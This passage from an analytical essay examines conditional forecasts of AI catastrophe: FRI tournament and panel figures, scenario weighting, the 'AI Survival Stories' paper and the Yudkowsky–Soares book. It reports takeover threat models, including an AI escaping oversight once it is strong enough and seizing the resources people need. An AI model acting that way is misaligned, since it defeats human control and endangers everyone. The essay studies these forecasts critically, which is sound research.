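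The two extinction questions also cover different events, although the consistency test assumes they cover the same one. In the tournament, participants gave the chance that AI causes extinction. The follow-up asked them for the chance of human extinction after AGI arrives, without mentioning a cause. Someone who took that wording literally would have included extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic.

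A fairer baseline for that question is the risk of extinction from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the full tournament's median estimates of this risk by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts in all fields. Superforecasters and AI experts gave the same numbers assuming AGI by 2070. Taken literally, these numbers mean that the AGI assumption made no difference to the forecasts, and that the apparent fourfold rise came from widening the question to include all causes of extinction.

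That reading probably goes too far. The all-cause medians come from everyone in the tournament, and the people who answered the follow-up were less worried about AI than the rest. Many respondents must have had AI in mind, since the question opened with an instruction to assume AGI. But the survey results do not show how many were thinking only of AI.

If the superforecasters did answer literally, part of their 1% must be subtracted before it can serve as an AI estimate, but it is unclear how much. Their medians for extinction from nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.09%. Subtracting their 0.38% for AI from their 1% for all causes leaves 0.62%. The two methods can disagree because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes.

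Subtracting between 0.09 and 0.62 percentage points leaves an AI risk of 0.38% to 0.91% given AGI. This raises the ceiling on the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 from about 22% to between 25% and 59%. The 13% forecast is below the ceiling across that whole range, but the 42% figure drawn from the Bostrom question is below it only towards the upper end. The test therefore can't rule out that superforecasters thought AGI was fairly likely by 2070.

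The two sets of answers were also collected at different times. Participants made their last tournament forecasts by 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, while the follow-up was under way. Anyone who became more worried in those months would have given a higher answer in the follow-up even if assuming AGI made no difference to their estimate. The effect was probably small, since Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers. Respondents to the follow-up also had no prizes and no team to challenge them, so they may have put less thought into it.

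The results for AI experts are even less reliable. The conditional medians come from 23 people, and only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. The experts were also an unusual group. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that about 42% of experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas and so might be more receptive to arguments about extinction, but the institute has not tested this.

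People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which they answer. When the institute surveyed the general public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about very small probabilities. Shrinking every answer by the same factor would not change the ceiling on arrival, because the ceiling is a ratio, but shrinking only the smallest answers would lower it.

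### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and in a mathematics contest.

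| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

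Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the experts had corrected for this, but the superforecasters had not.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer either group's probability of extinction.

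The superforecasters underestimated AI progress over three years and may well have underestimated it over fifty, which is a reason to doubt their arrival forecasts. Suppose a forecaster keeps the 1% risk with AGI by 2070 and the 0.11% risk without it, but raises her probability that AGI arrives by then. At 50%, her estimate of the total risk by 2100 rises from 0.225% to about 0.55%. At 90% it is about 0.9%, and at 100% it is only 1%. Anyone who thinks the true figure is 10% must therefore disagree with the superforecasters about how dangerous AGI would be, as well as about when it will arrive.

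The two disagreements may be connected, because earlier arrival of AGI leaves more time for extinction before 2100. A superforecaster who came to expect AGI much sooner might also raise her 1% estimate for 2100. Her 3% estimate for 2200 suggests that she thinks the extra time matters. Benchmark scores can't show whether the 1% was right. The arrival forecasts can be checked further in 2030, when the Bostrom question reaches its first deadline.

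## The 2026 expert panel: catastrophe given slow or rapid progress

A newer Forecasting Research Institute project asks for forecasts conditional on how far AI has progressed by the end of 2030, instead of on whether AGI has arrived. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The institute also puts its questions to superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

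One question in that wave was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate probabilities for slow and rapid AI progress. The 2022 tournament had an unconditional question about almost the same event.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a related survey by the institute that used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. The scenarios are roughly as follows.

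| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Better than humans at most mental and physical tasks |
| Research | Reviews of the literature as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research done in months or even days |
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | All of them, better than any human freelancer |
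| Robots | Can unload a dishwasher in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. AI could be far ahead in software and far behind in robotics, so forecasters pick whichever scenario fits best overall.

Panelists pick the scenario that fits best, so the three scenarios cover every possible future. Even if progress stopped tomorrow, the slow scenario would be the closest match. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is therefore the sum of three terms, one for each scenario. The earlier studies covered the risk if AGI arrived by 2070, and readers had to work out or guess the risk if it did not.

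The slow-progress condition covers only the years through 2030, so AGI could still arrive later, for example in 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The risk given slow progress therefore includes the risk from AGI that arrives after 2030.

### Five times the risk, or twelve

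| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Given rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rapid minus slow, in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

The institute's headline for these results, "a roughly 5x increase", is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight because small changes in the slow-progress figure change it greatly. It would be 10 if that figure were 0.1% and 20 if it were 0.05%. In percentage points, the gap is smallest for 2030.

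The 2030 figures are also odd because the scenario they assume and the catastrophe they estimate have the same deadline. If AI reached the rapid scenario only in the last weeks of 2030, it would have almost no time to cause deaths before the deadline. Much of the 1% must therefore come from futures where AI reaches that scenario earlier, or from less capable systems along the way.

The ratio is still five in 2100, which is more surprising. If a slow start only delayed the danger by a decade or two, the two figures for 2100 should be fairly close, because AI would have 70 years to catch up. Either the experts think slow progress to 2030 is a sign that AI will stay limited for much longer, or they think an early arrival is more dangerous in itself. Their written explanations somewhat support the second view. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy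 and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

Most of the panel expects a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

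These figures are unconditional, but the dates that go with them assume that the event happens. On that assumption, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. If the assumption is that the event happens before the end of 2050, the experts' unconditional probability is 62% × 50%, or 31%, by 2035 and about 16% by 2031. Reading "50% by 2035" as unconditional would then overstate the experts' probability by more than half.

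The institute's summary gives the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity under slow and rapid progress. It gives no figures for moderate progress or from the other two groups. Guessing the superforecasters' estimates would be risky, because they were more worried than the experts about the smaller event, but in the 2022 tournament they were far less worried than the AI experts about the larger one.

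### An unconditional estimate

To get one probability from the scenarios, a reader needs a weight for each. In the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025, the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. If m is the missing risk given moderate progress, the total by 2100 is:

28% × 2% + 49% × m + 23% × 10% = 2.86% + 49% × m

The risk given moderate progress presumably lies between the other two. If it is as low as 2%, the total is 3.8%, and if it is as high as 10%, the total is 7.8%. The same calculation gives a total of 1.9% to 3.9% by 2050.

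All of this is well below the 12% that the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave for such a catastrophe by 2100. Even the panel's 10%, which assumes rapid progress, is below that 12%, which assumes nothing. The likeliest reason is that different people answered. The tournament's AI experts were a small group, and many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, while the panel is larger and includes many economists and policy researchers. The panel's total is still above the 2.13% from the tournament's superforecasters, unless the panel's medians are a poor guide to its members' own totals. (The weights are averages and the risks are medians, so no single panelist need hold the combined view.)

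### Were the weights probabilities?

For the first-wave weights, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Its report described the average answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a problem because the question did not ask for probabilities.

Critics objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. One critic asked readers to imagine a survey asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might reasonably answer 100%.

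The two numbers can be the same. A panelist might give rapid progress a 23% chance and be certain that the whole panel will recognise it if it comes. She then expects a vote of 100% with probability 23% and a vote of 0% otherwise, which averages to 23%. The institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is that average, even though she is sure the vote itself won't be 23%.

They come apart once she expects the panel to disagree. Say she thinks 70% of panelists will choose the right scenario and 15% will choose each of the wrong ones. A share of 23% then corresponds to this probability of rapid progress:

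(23% − 15%) / (70% − 15%) ≈ 14.5%

By the same method, her probability of slow progress is about 24%, not 28%, leaving 62% for moderate progress. Disagreement among the voters pulls all the shares towards one-third, so the published 23% would overstate her probability of rapid progress.

Probably few panelists worked any of this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had simply given his own probability. If most people did the same, the institute's original description was more accurate than the question's wording suggests. Readers can't tell from the published averages how many people answered the question as worded and how many gave their own probability.

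The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about a vote, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a vote provides a result to score the forecasts against. They also said they trust the panel's collective verdict more than any one member's, since a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened. They thought the mistake did not greatly affect their main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

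Asking panelists about the vote makes sense because the institute needs forecasts it can score. But it could also ask the simpler question, what their own probabilities are, as one of the critics proposed, and score only the forecasts of the vote.

Another complaint was that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress, such as robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so a forecaster who expects AI to stagnate has nothing lower to choose. This might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. One of the researchers replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both points are fair, but the choice of scenarios could still have affected the answers. Giving a second group a different set of scenarios would test this.

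### Newer weights

Karger, Kuusela and their co-authors collected newer weights between October 2025 and February 2026. This time they asked for probabilities and checked that each person's answers added up to 100%. The next table applies these weights to the panel's risk estimates, again varying the risk given moderate progress from 2% to 10%.

| Who gave the weights | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Combined risk by 2100 |
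|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, first wave (shares of the vote) | 28% | 49% | 23% | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 3% to 6.4% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41% | 18.1% | 3.4% to 6.7% |

AI experts in the same survey gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

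These weights answer the objection about vote shares, but they still depend on a panel's judgement. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, which can differ from the scenario that happens. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to choose it 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it does not. The forecaster's answer should then be 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or about 36%.

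The combined risk depends less on the choice of weights than on the missing figure for moderate progress. Switching from the first row to any other moves either end of the range by less than 1.5 percentage points, while raising the moderate risk from 2% to 10% adds 3 to 4 points. If the moderate risk is between 2% and 10%, the combined risk is too, whatever the weights. The dispute over the weights matters much more for anyone who quotes the 23% on its own as a forecast of rapid progress.

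The newer weights are also a few months older than the risk estimates, and the panel's views have been changing. Between the first wave and the eighth, which ran in spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89. If the panel now also thinks rapid progress is more likely, the combined risk should be higher. Moving ten percentage points of weight from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the combined risk.

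### The gap between the scenarios

The risk by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Faster progress may not cause all of that difference, because worlds with rapid progress may also differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, some of which could be dangerous whatever the speed of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to treating the whole difference as harm from faster progress when it writes that its scenarios let it "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress".

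An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose the great powers are equally likely to become bitter rivals or to stay on good terms. Rivals spend heavily on AI, so progress is rapid in 90% of the worlds with rivalry and in 10% of the others, and is slow in the rest. Suppose also that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 11% with rivalry and 1% without it, and that the speed of progress makes no difference to either figure. The conditional risks are then:

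Given rapid progress: 90% × 11% + 10% × 1% = 10%

Given slow progress: 10% × 11% + 90% × 1% = 2%

These are exactly the panel's medians for 2100, even though faster progress does no harm in this case. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid can infer that she probably lives in a world with rivalry, which causes the danger.

The panelists need not believe anything so extreme, and other differences could have the opposite effect. A war that cut off the supply of chips would slow AI down and might also lead desperate governments to use the AI they had more recklessly. The institute's definition of rapid progress requires AI to be as reliable as people, which may be more likely if AI turns out to be easy to control. In those cases the 8 points would understate the harm from speed.

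The same development could sometimes be either an effect or a cause of rapid progress. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of eight large democracies become authoritarian by 2040. Any catastrophe that follows from this is part of the effect of rapid progress if AI helps bring the change about, for instance by making surveillance easier, but not if authoritarian governments speed AI up by removing restraints.

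The panel's cybercrime forecasts suggest that assuming rapid progress also changes what experts believe about the present. The median expert expected the FBI to record losses of $25 billion in 2026 given slow progress to 2030, and $31 billion given rapid progress. AI advances in 2028 or 2029 can't affect losses in 2026, and that year was nearly half over when the experts answered. Faster progress in the remaining months might account for some of the $6 billion difference. The rest presumably reflects inferences about the present, such as that criminals already have better tools than the expert had thought.

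Some evidence also supports the institute's view. Its panelists attributed the higher risk to the shorter time to adapt, so many of them probably meant their answers as a judgement about the effect of speed. The figures for catastrophes from all causes offer another check. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, leaving 5% for everything else. Given slow progress, the AI risk was 2% and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5% for everything else. If the experts had pictured rapid worlds as more violent in general, the risk from other causes should have been higher in them. The check is rough because it subtracts medians, and it would miss a rivalry that was dangerous only because it made AI developers careless.

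In statistics, identifying an effect means showing that the data determine its size, and partially identifying it usually means showing that its size must fall within a certain range. The two conditional forecasts don't establish such a range, because the true effect could be zero, as in the example, or more than 8 points. The institute's phrase is defensible only in the looser sense that speed probably accounts for some of the gap.

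Karger and colleagues were more careful about a similar subtraction. Economists expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. Karger's team attributed the 4.2-point difference to AI and converted it into about 10 million lost jobs. In a footnote, they added that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from those with slow progress in ways beyond AI's capabilities, and that the gap was not "a cleanly identified causal effect".

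Deliberately slowing AI down might not cut the risk from the panel's 10% for rapid progress to its 2% for slow progress, because experts who imagine slow progress may be thinking of a world where AI is hard to improve. If governments held AI back in a world where it was easy to improve, progress could become rapid soon after a developer broke the rules or the rules lapsed. The risk in that world could be well above 2%, though it might also be lower if the governments used the time well.

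A survey could measure an intervention's effect on risk by describing the intervention itself. In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters how each of six policies would change growth and employment if a government adopted it on its own. Panelists could likewise be asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if governments limited the training of new AI systems until 2030.

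## Estimates that include a choice not to build it

Advanced AI might not arrive, either because it is too hard to build or because people decide not to build it. An unconditional estimate allows for both possibilities, but forecasters seldom report them separately. A reader who sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 can't tell how much of the other 50% reflects technical difficulty and how much reflects a choice not to build it. The difference matters because laws, treaties and public opinion can change whether people build AGI, but not whether it is feasible.

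### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, give each reason its own probability. They start from a two-premise argument: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
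- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

"Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival. By definition, weaker AI cannot cause the catastrophe in question, so the last term of the law of total probability is zero. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not include a future in which AI governs but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

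The method works like a series of coin tosses. Humanity tosses the first coin and survives if it lands heads. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, and four tails in a row mean destruction. Each coin can have its own bias, so the probability of destruction is:

P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

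Cappelen and his co-authors calculate this for five imaginary people. The first four rows below show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail, and the last row shows the paper's totals. The two rows between them come from multiplying the chances of failure in pairs.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
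| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| AI becomes extremely powerful | 1% | 25% | 72% | 66.5% | 81% |
| Destruction if it does | 1% | 25% | 30% | 72% | 81% |
| Destruction overall | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Dropping the first two stories turns each total into an estimate that assumes advanced AI is built. The strong optimist's figure rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, while the pessimist's rises only from 65.6% to 81%.

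A reader can also rule out only the technical plateau and keep the chance of a ban, which makes the moderate optimist's estimate 12.5%. Any of her three figures (6.25%, 12.5% and 25%) could appear in print as her "p(doom)".

Two of the paper's numbers need correcting. A "hesitant pessimist" gives each survival story between a 5% and a 25% chance, and the paper puts her total chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is the chance that four stories all fail at 75% each; 24% is the result for five. The paper also has the strong optimist rating survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. That ratio applies to destruction, which the optimist rates 6,561 times less likely, while she rates survival about three times likelier.

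Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, she must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of saving humanity. Cappelen and colleagues consider that a strong position. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were far more confident than that, though over a much shorter period.

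### How long a ban has to last

These estimates depend heavily on the period they cover. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, whereas most other forecasters stop at 2070, 2100 or 2200. A ban with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 93% chance of lasting until 2100, but only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. The paper argues that small risks of oversight failing also build up over time, and a 0.1% annual risk would give oversight the same odds as the ban. Low expectations for bans and oversight over millennia are therefore weak evidence about how they would fare this century.

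Cappelen and colleagues list three obstacles to even a short ban: people do not agree that AI threatens humanity, companies and governments have much to gain from it, and stopping alone leaves the risk from rivals in place. They think accidents could overcome the first obstacle and help with the third. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and the devices that cause it are not generally banned. To lead to a ban, an AI accident would also have to be clearly the AI's fault and hard to blame on something engineers could fix.

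Estimates that assume advanced AI is built are harder to interpret if accidents can lead to bans, because assuming it is built is different from assuming bans are impossible. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is built, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% in the hard case and 10% in the easy one. She expects accidents to bring a ban in 60% of the hard cases and 10% of the easy ones. Her overall risk is 20.5%, and her risk given that AI is built is about 32%. If bans were impossible, the risk would be 45%. The 32% is lower because bans are more likely in the hard cases, so the AI that gets built is more often easy to control.

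Safety work can also move the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. For example, such a device might cut the risk of catastrophe if advanced AI is built from 40% to 30%, but raise the chance that somebody builds it from 50% to 80%. The overall risk would then rise from 20% to 24%. This doesn't show that preventing accidents is a bad idea, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that any one accident may do little to bring about a ban.

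Some cases could belong to either plateau. Research might stall because nobody will pay for it, or governments might ban something that would never have worked. Cappelen and colleagues let readers classify such cases as they like, because the choice does not change the total. But anyone who wants to know how much a treaty could achieve needs to count the two plateaus separately.

### What the book's title assumes

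The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is a conditional claim. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the full version, which is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding" of AI. An artificial superintelligence here means AI that surpasses every human at all mental tasks.

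Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI, so the claim does not cover catastrophes from weaker systems. Nor does it cover a superintelligence built in a very different way. But according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky AI and Human 2026*, a summary of a discussion that included Max More, Yudkowsky thinks any "black-box" method would lead to much the same problems, because they aren't specific to today's language models. One builder is enough to meet the condition, so it fails only if every developer in the world holds back.

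Someone can be nearly certain of this claim and still expect humanity to survive. A 95% risk if anyone builds a superintelligence, multiplied by a 10% chance that anyone does, gives a total risk of 9.5%. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of doom given AGI at about 90%, but its author wrote in the comments that he was "reasonably optimistic that we can just stop building AGI".

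Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a halt, and MIRI includes a draft treaty in the book's online resources. It is unclear how likely they think a halt is. In Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares said that the appetite for one "isn't very high". He thought this was mostly because people had not noticed the problem, and might change once they did. He also said that he was not predicting that everyone would die, and compared AI to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which countries agreed to ban. But he expected superintelligence to arrive eventually if companies kept racing, probably within 20 years.

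Soares gave no probability of a halt in the interview. His earlier review of Carlsmith's report put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at only 10% if APS systems became feasible by 2070, and that 10% had to include any successful halt. In the New York Times profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. If that estimate is unconditional, it leaves at most 0.5% for a halt and every other means of survival combined. Yudkowsky may have been assuming that nobody stops the companies, but the quotation doesn't include that condition.

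The laboratories' pauses in 2026 and the calls for slower development are some evidence that restraint is more likely than it seemed when Soares gave his interview, but they are fairly weak evidence for a lasting halt. A company that pauses usually means to resume, and its pause does not bind its rivals. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, and coordinate with one another. Pauses and public warnings relate mostly to the first condition, and the third is probably the hardest to meet. A pause of a few weeks also has almost no effect on the chance that advanced AI arrives by 2100.

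Some of the book's critics overlook that its claim is conditional. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, although they wrote the book to prevent that. Other critics dispute only how likely superintelligence is to be built. WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* mentions some who doubt that current training methods can reach even human-level intelligence. If they are right, the danger the book describes won't arise, but its claim about what would happen if superintelligence were built could still be true.

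### Objections to the conditional claim

Soares argued to Bateman that companies tune AI systems on vast amounts of data without understanding the result, so a system can end up with goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, he said, and a superintelligence would take the resources that people need to live. He compared this to builders who destroy an ants' nest while putting up a skyscraper, with no ill will towards the ants. Bateman replied that humans, unlike the ants, would be watching the AI as it developed and could switch it off. Soares agreed that this improves the odds, but not by much, because developers can learn from failures only while the AI is too weak to escape, and the first failure after that would be final.

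The argument makes catastrophe plausible, but showing that it is nearly certain is much harder. In *AI Survival Stories*, if advanced AI is built, catastrophe requires both alignment and oversight to fail, so a 99% risk means giving each about a 99.5% chance of failing. Even the paper's pessimist gives each only a 90% chance of failing, for a conditional risk of 81%.

One reason to doubt that everyone would die is that an AI might care about people slightly. A commenter on *P(doom|AGI) is high* quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI could plausibly care "a little bit" about the civilisation that created it. The commenter added that a moderate desire for influence is not enough for doom, since an AI might pursue limited, local goals much as people do. If a superintelligence were as powerful as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, keeping humanity alive might take very little of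 its resources, so even slight concern could be enough. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over the Earth but leaves people something like a wildlife refuge. That outcome would contradict the claim that everyone dies, though many people would still call it an existential catastrophe.

This is the strongest objection because it grants that AI will have unintended goals and enormous power but denies that everyone must die as a result. It doesn't show that the risk is low, since an AI that cared a little about humans might still care more about something that required their land and energy. The post's author replied that nobody had come close to solving any of the main problems of alignment.

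Other critics think the book fails to support its claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call it the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom but object to its lack of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since their own critics say their work will destroy the world. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the book's thesis is about current techniques but its argument is an abstract one about smarter-than-human intelligence. An abstract argument could support the thesis if it applied to every kind of superintelligence, but that would make the clause about techniques unnecessary, so the book needs to show what makes current techniques especially dangerous.

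The same clause may also make the estimate less useful. In the comments on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects to asking about superintelligence "under present conditions using present techniques" because developers will use whatever techniques exist when they build it. The answer could therefore greatly overstate the risk, and the reader expects people to mistake it for a forecast of what will happen on the world's current path. The objection is stronger if techniques change a lot. If future systems are still black boxes, Yudkowsky would say that his claim applies to them too.

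### "Largely unimpeded" at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares presented the book at a public event at Harvard, where the audience answered a survey before and after. He and the moderator, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They took the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey and added: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention."

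This makes the question only partly conditional. Respondents had to assume that neither governments nor anyone else would stop the companies, but they could still allow for the companies failing to build advanced AI or choosing not to. For the forecaster who expected accidents to lead to bans, the equivalent figure is 45%, because it includes the dangerous cases that a ban would otherwise have stopped.

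Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match responses from 89 people across the two surveys.

Respondents chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. The change was largest among people who knew least about the subject.

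| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining respondent had heard nothing about the subject before. The drop among experts comes from only two people. Social pressure may explain some of the rise, since respondents had just heard one of the book's authors argue for a high answer, though the survey was anonymous.

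Before the event, the audience's mean was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The surveys differed in other ways too, so the gap can't simply be attributed to the added assumption. The Harvard respondents had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in its title, they answered more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

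The assumption could explain the whole gap between the two means only if the audience thought that companies had at most about a one-in-three chance of going unimpeded (16.2% is about a third of 50.5%) and that any intervention would remove the risk entirely. That would be an extreme view, and it seems likelier that most of the gap comes from who was in the audience. To measure the effect of the assumption, Kestin and Soares could have given a randomly chosen half of the audience the original wording.

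The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. If similar events persuaded enough people to support a halt, their conditional estimates could rise while the unconditional risk fell.

### When a forecast changes what people do

Yudkowsky and Soares hope for something like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that MIRI thinks the public might turn against AI if somebody made the case against it clearly and without hedging. A forecaster who could influence the public that much cannot simply publish her unconditional estimate, because readers' response may make it wrong.

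In a hypothetical case, building superintelligence carries a 90% risk of catastrophe, and the chance of a halt always equals the total risk that a famous forecaster publishes.

| Published total | Chance of a halt | Chance that somebody builds it | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 9% | 9% | 91% | 82% |
| 47.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 47.4% |

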